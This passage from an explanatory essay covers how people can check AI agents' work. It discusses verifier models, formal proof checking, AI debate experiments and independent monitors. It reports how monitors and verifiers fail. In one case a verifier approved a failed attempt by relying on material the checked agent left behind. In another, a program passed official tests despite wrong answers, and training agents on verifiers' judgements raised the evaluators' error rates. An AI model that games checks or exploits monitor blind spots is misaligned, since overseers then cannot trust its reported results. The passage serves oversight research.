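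The researchers used this system to choose the best of five attempts at computer tasks. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, it chose a successful one 30 times. A verifier that used the same model but read only the log did so 24 times. However, when the system checked an agent's work during a run, the run took about ten times as long.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Gandalf can still be wrong because an AI model makes the final judgement. A proof checker, by contrast, is a small program that applies fixed rules and accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

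Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. Users don't have to read the proofs, which *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts at about 1.5 million lines per library on average.

A lot of work can stay hidden without harm, as in a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The first proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long and took experts months to verify. Claude's version, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A computer has checked all of it, and a person can find out what it proves by reading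 one sentence.

This is an exception to the five conditions. Nobody needs to find or interpret the steps that led to the proof, because a mistake in any of them would have made the checker reject it. But someone must still judge whether the proved statement is the one they wanted. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the programs calculate the right answer, or that they are safe with larger inputs.

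The teacher whose school-trip app showed every child's medical notes to any parent could be misled in the same way. A proof checker could correctly accept a proof that "nobody can see medical notes without signing in", because the faulty line of code satisfies that statement. If she read the sentence carefully, she might object that it should say "nobody except the child's parents and teachers". But the checker works with a version in a formal language she can't read, so she would need an expert to confirm that the two mean the same thing, though that is a much smaller job than reading the app's code.

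Proofs also need a precise statement to prove. Software could prove that the traveller's converted amounts add up to the total, but not that the faded number on the taxi receipt is an 18.

### Letting two models argue

AI systems can present arguments for a person to judge instead of delivering a verdict. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models defend opposite answers to a question about a story. The models could read the story, but the human judges saw only the arguments and the passages quoted in them. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

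Part of that gain may come simply from hearing something about the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made a stricter comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with people as debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* that people did about as well without the arguments as with them.

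Criticism from one side can help too. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that AI-written critiques of summaries helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed.

These experiments are encouraging because the judges did not need the debaters' knowledge, but checking hidden subagents is quite a different task. The debates offered two answers, one of them right, while an expense report may contain several errors that neither side mentions. Both debaters could also read the whole text. If a subagent's failed search is missing from the log, an opponent that reads the same log can't bring it up.

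### Who checks the checker?

If the traveller can't judge the agent's report, they may not be able to judge a verifier's report on it either. A third system could check the verifier, but then someone would have to check the third system.

Making the checks independent can weaken this regress. Suppose two monitors each miss 46% of the decisions worth raising, as GLM-5.3 did. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only about 21% of those decisions (0.46 × 0.46), but the second monitor adds nothing if it always makes the same mistakes as the first. Using models from different companies may help, but it isn't enough if they rely on the same evidence. In two of its six errors, Agent-as-a-Verifier approved a failed attempt because its checks relied on material left behind by the agent being checked. A different model running the same checks would have made the same mistake.

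Users could also rely on a verifier if they knew its error rate, as people rely on medical tests without understanding the chemistry. Gandalf's error rate of 9.2% is not much higher than the rate at which the two bankers disagreed with each other, which was 7.9% of the criteria. But an error rate measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. Archipelago's doubled between banking and errands, and nobody has measured either system on the traveller's receipts. The rate can also rise if a company trains its agents on the verifier's judgements, which is one purpose of such systems. Similar training raised the human evaluators' error rate in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

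The traveller could test the verifier by adding five receipts and giving it deliberately wrong amounts for them. A verifier that catches half of such errors has only a 3% chance of catching all five. The test requires no knowledge of AI, although catching five obvious errors would be weak evidence that the verifier catches subtle ones.

The best reply to the regress is evidence small enough for a person to inspect. In one of the computer tasks, a program passed the official tests although it sometimes gave wrong answers. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one, a table of four numbers, for which the program's answer did not satisfy the equation in the task. Anyone who can do the multiplication can confirm the error without trusting the verifier or repeating its search. Similarly, the traveller could check the figure 78 against a picture of the taxi receipt shown beside it.

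Showing that a report has no errors usually takes more evidence than showing that it has one. A single receipt can prove an error, but "I checked all forty and found no errors" depends on forty separate readings, any of which could be mistaken. A verifier could make that claim easier to check by cropping the amount from each photograph and placing it beside the figure in the spreadsheet. The traveller could then compare the forty pairs in a few minutes, without relying on the verifier's opinion of those amounts.
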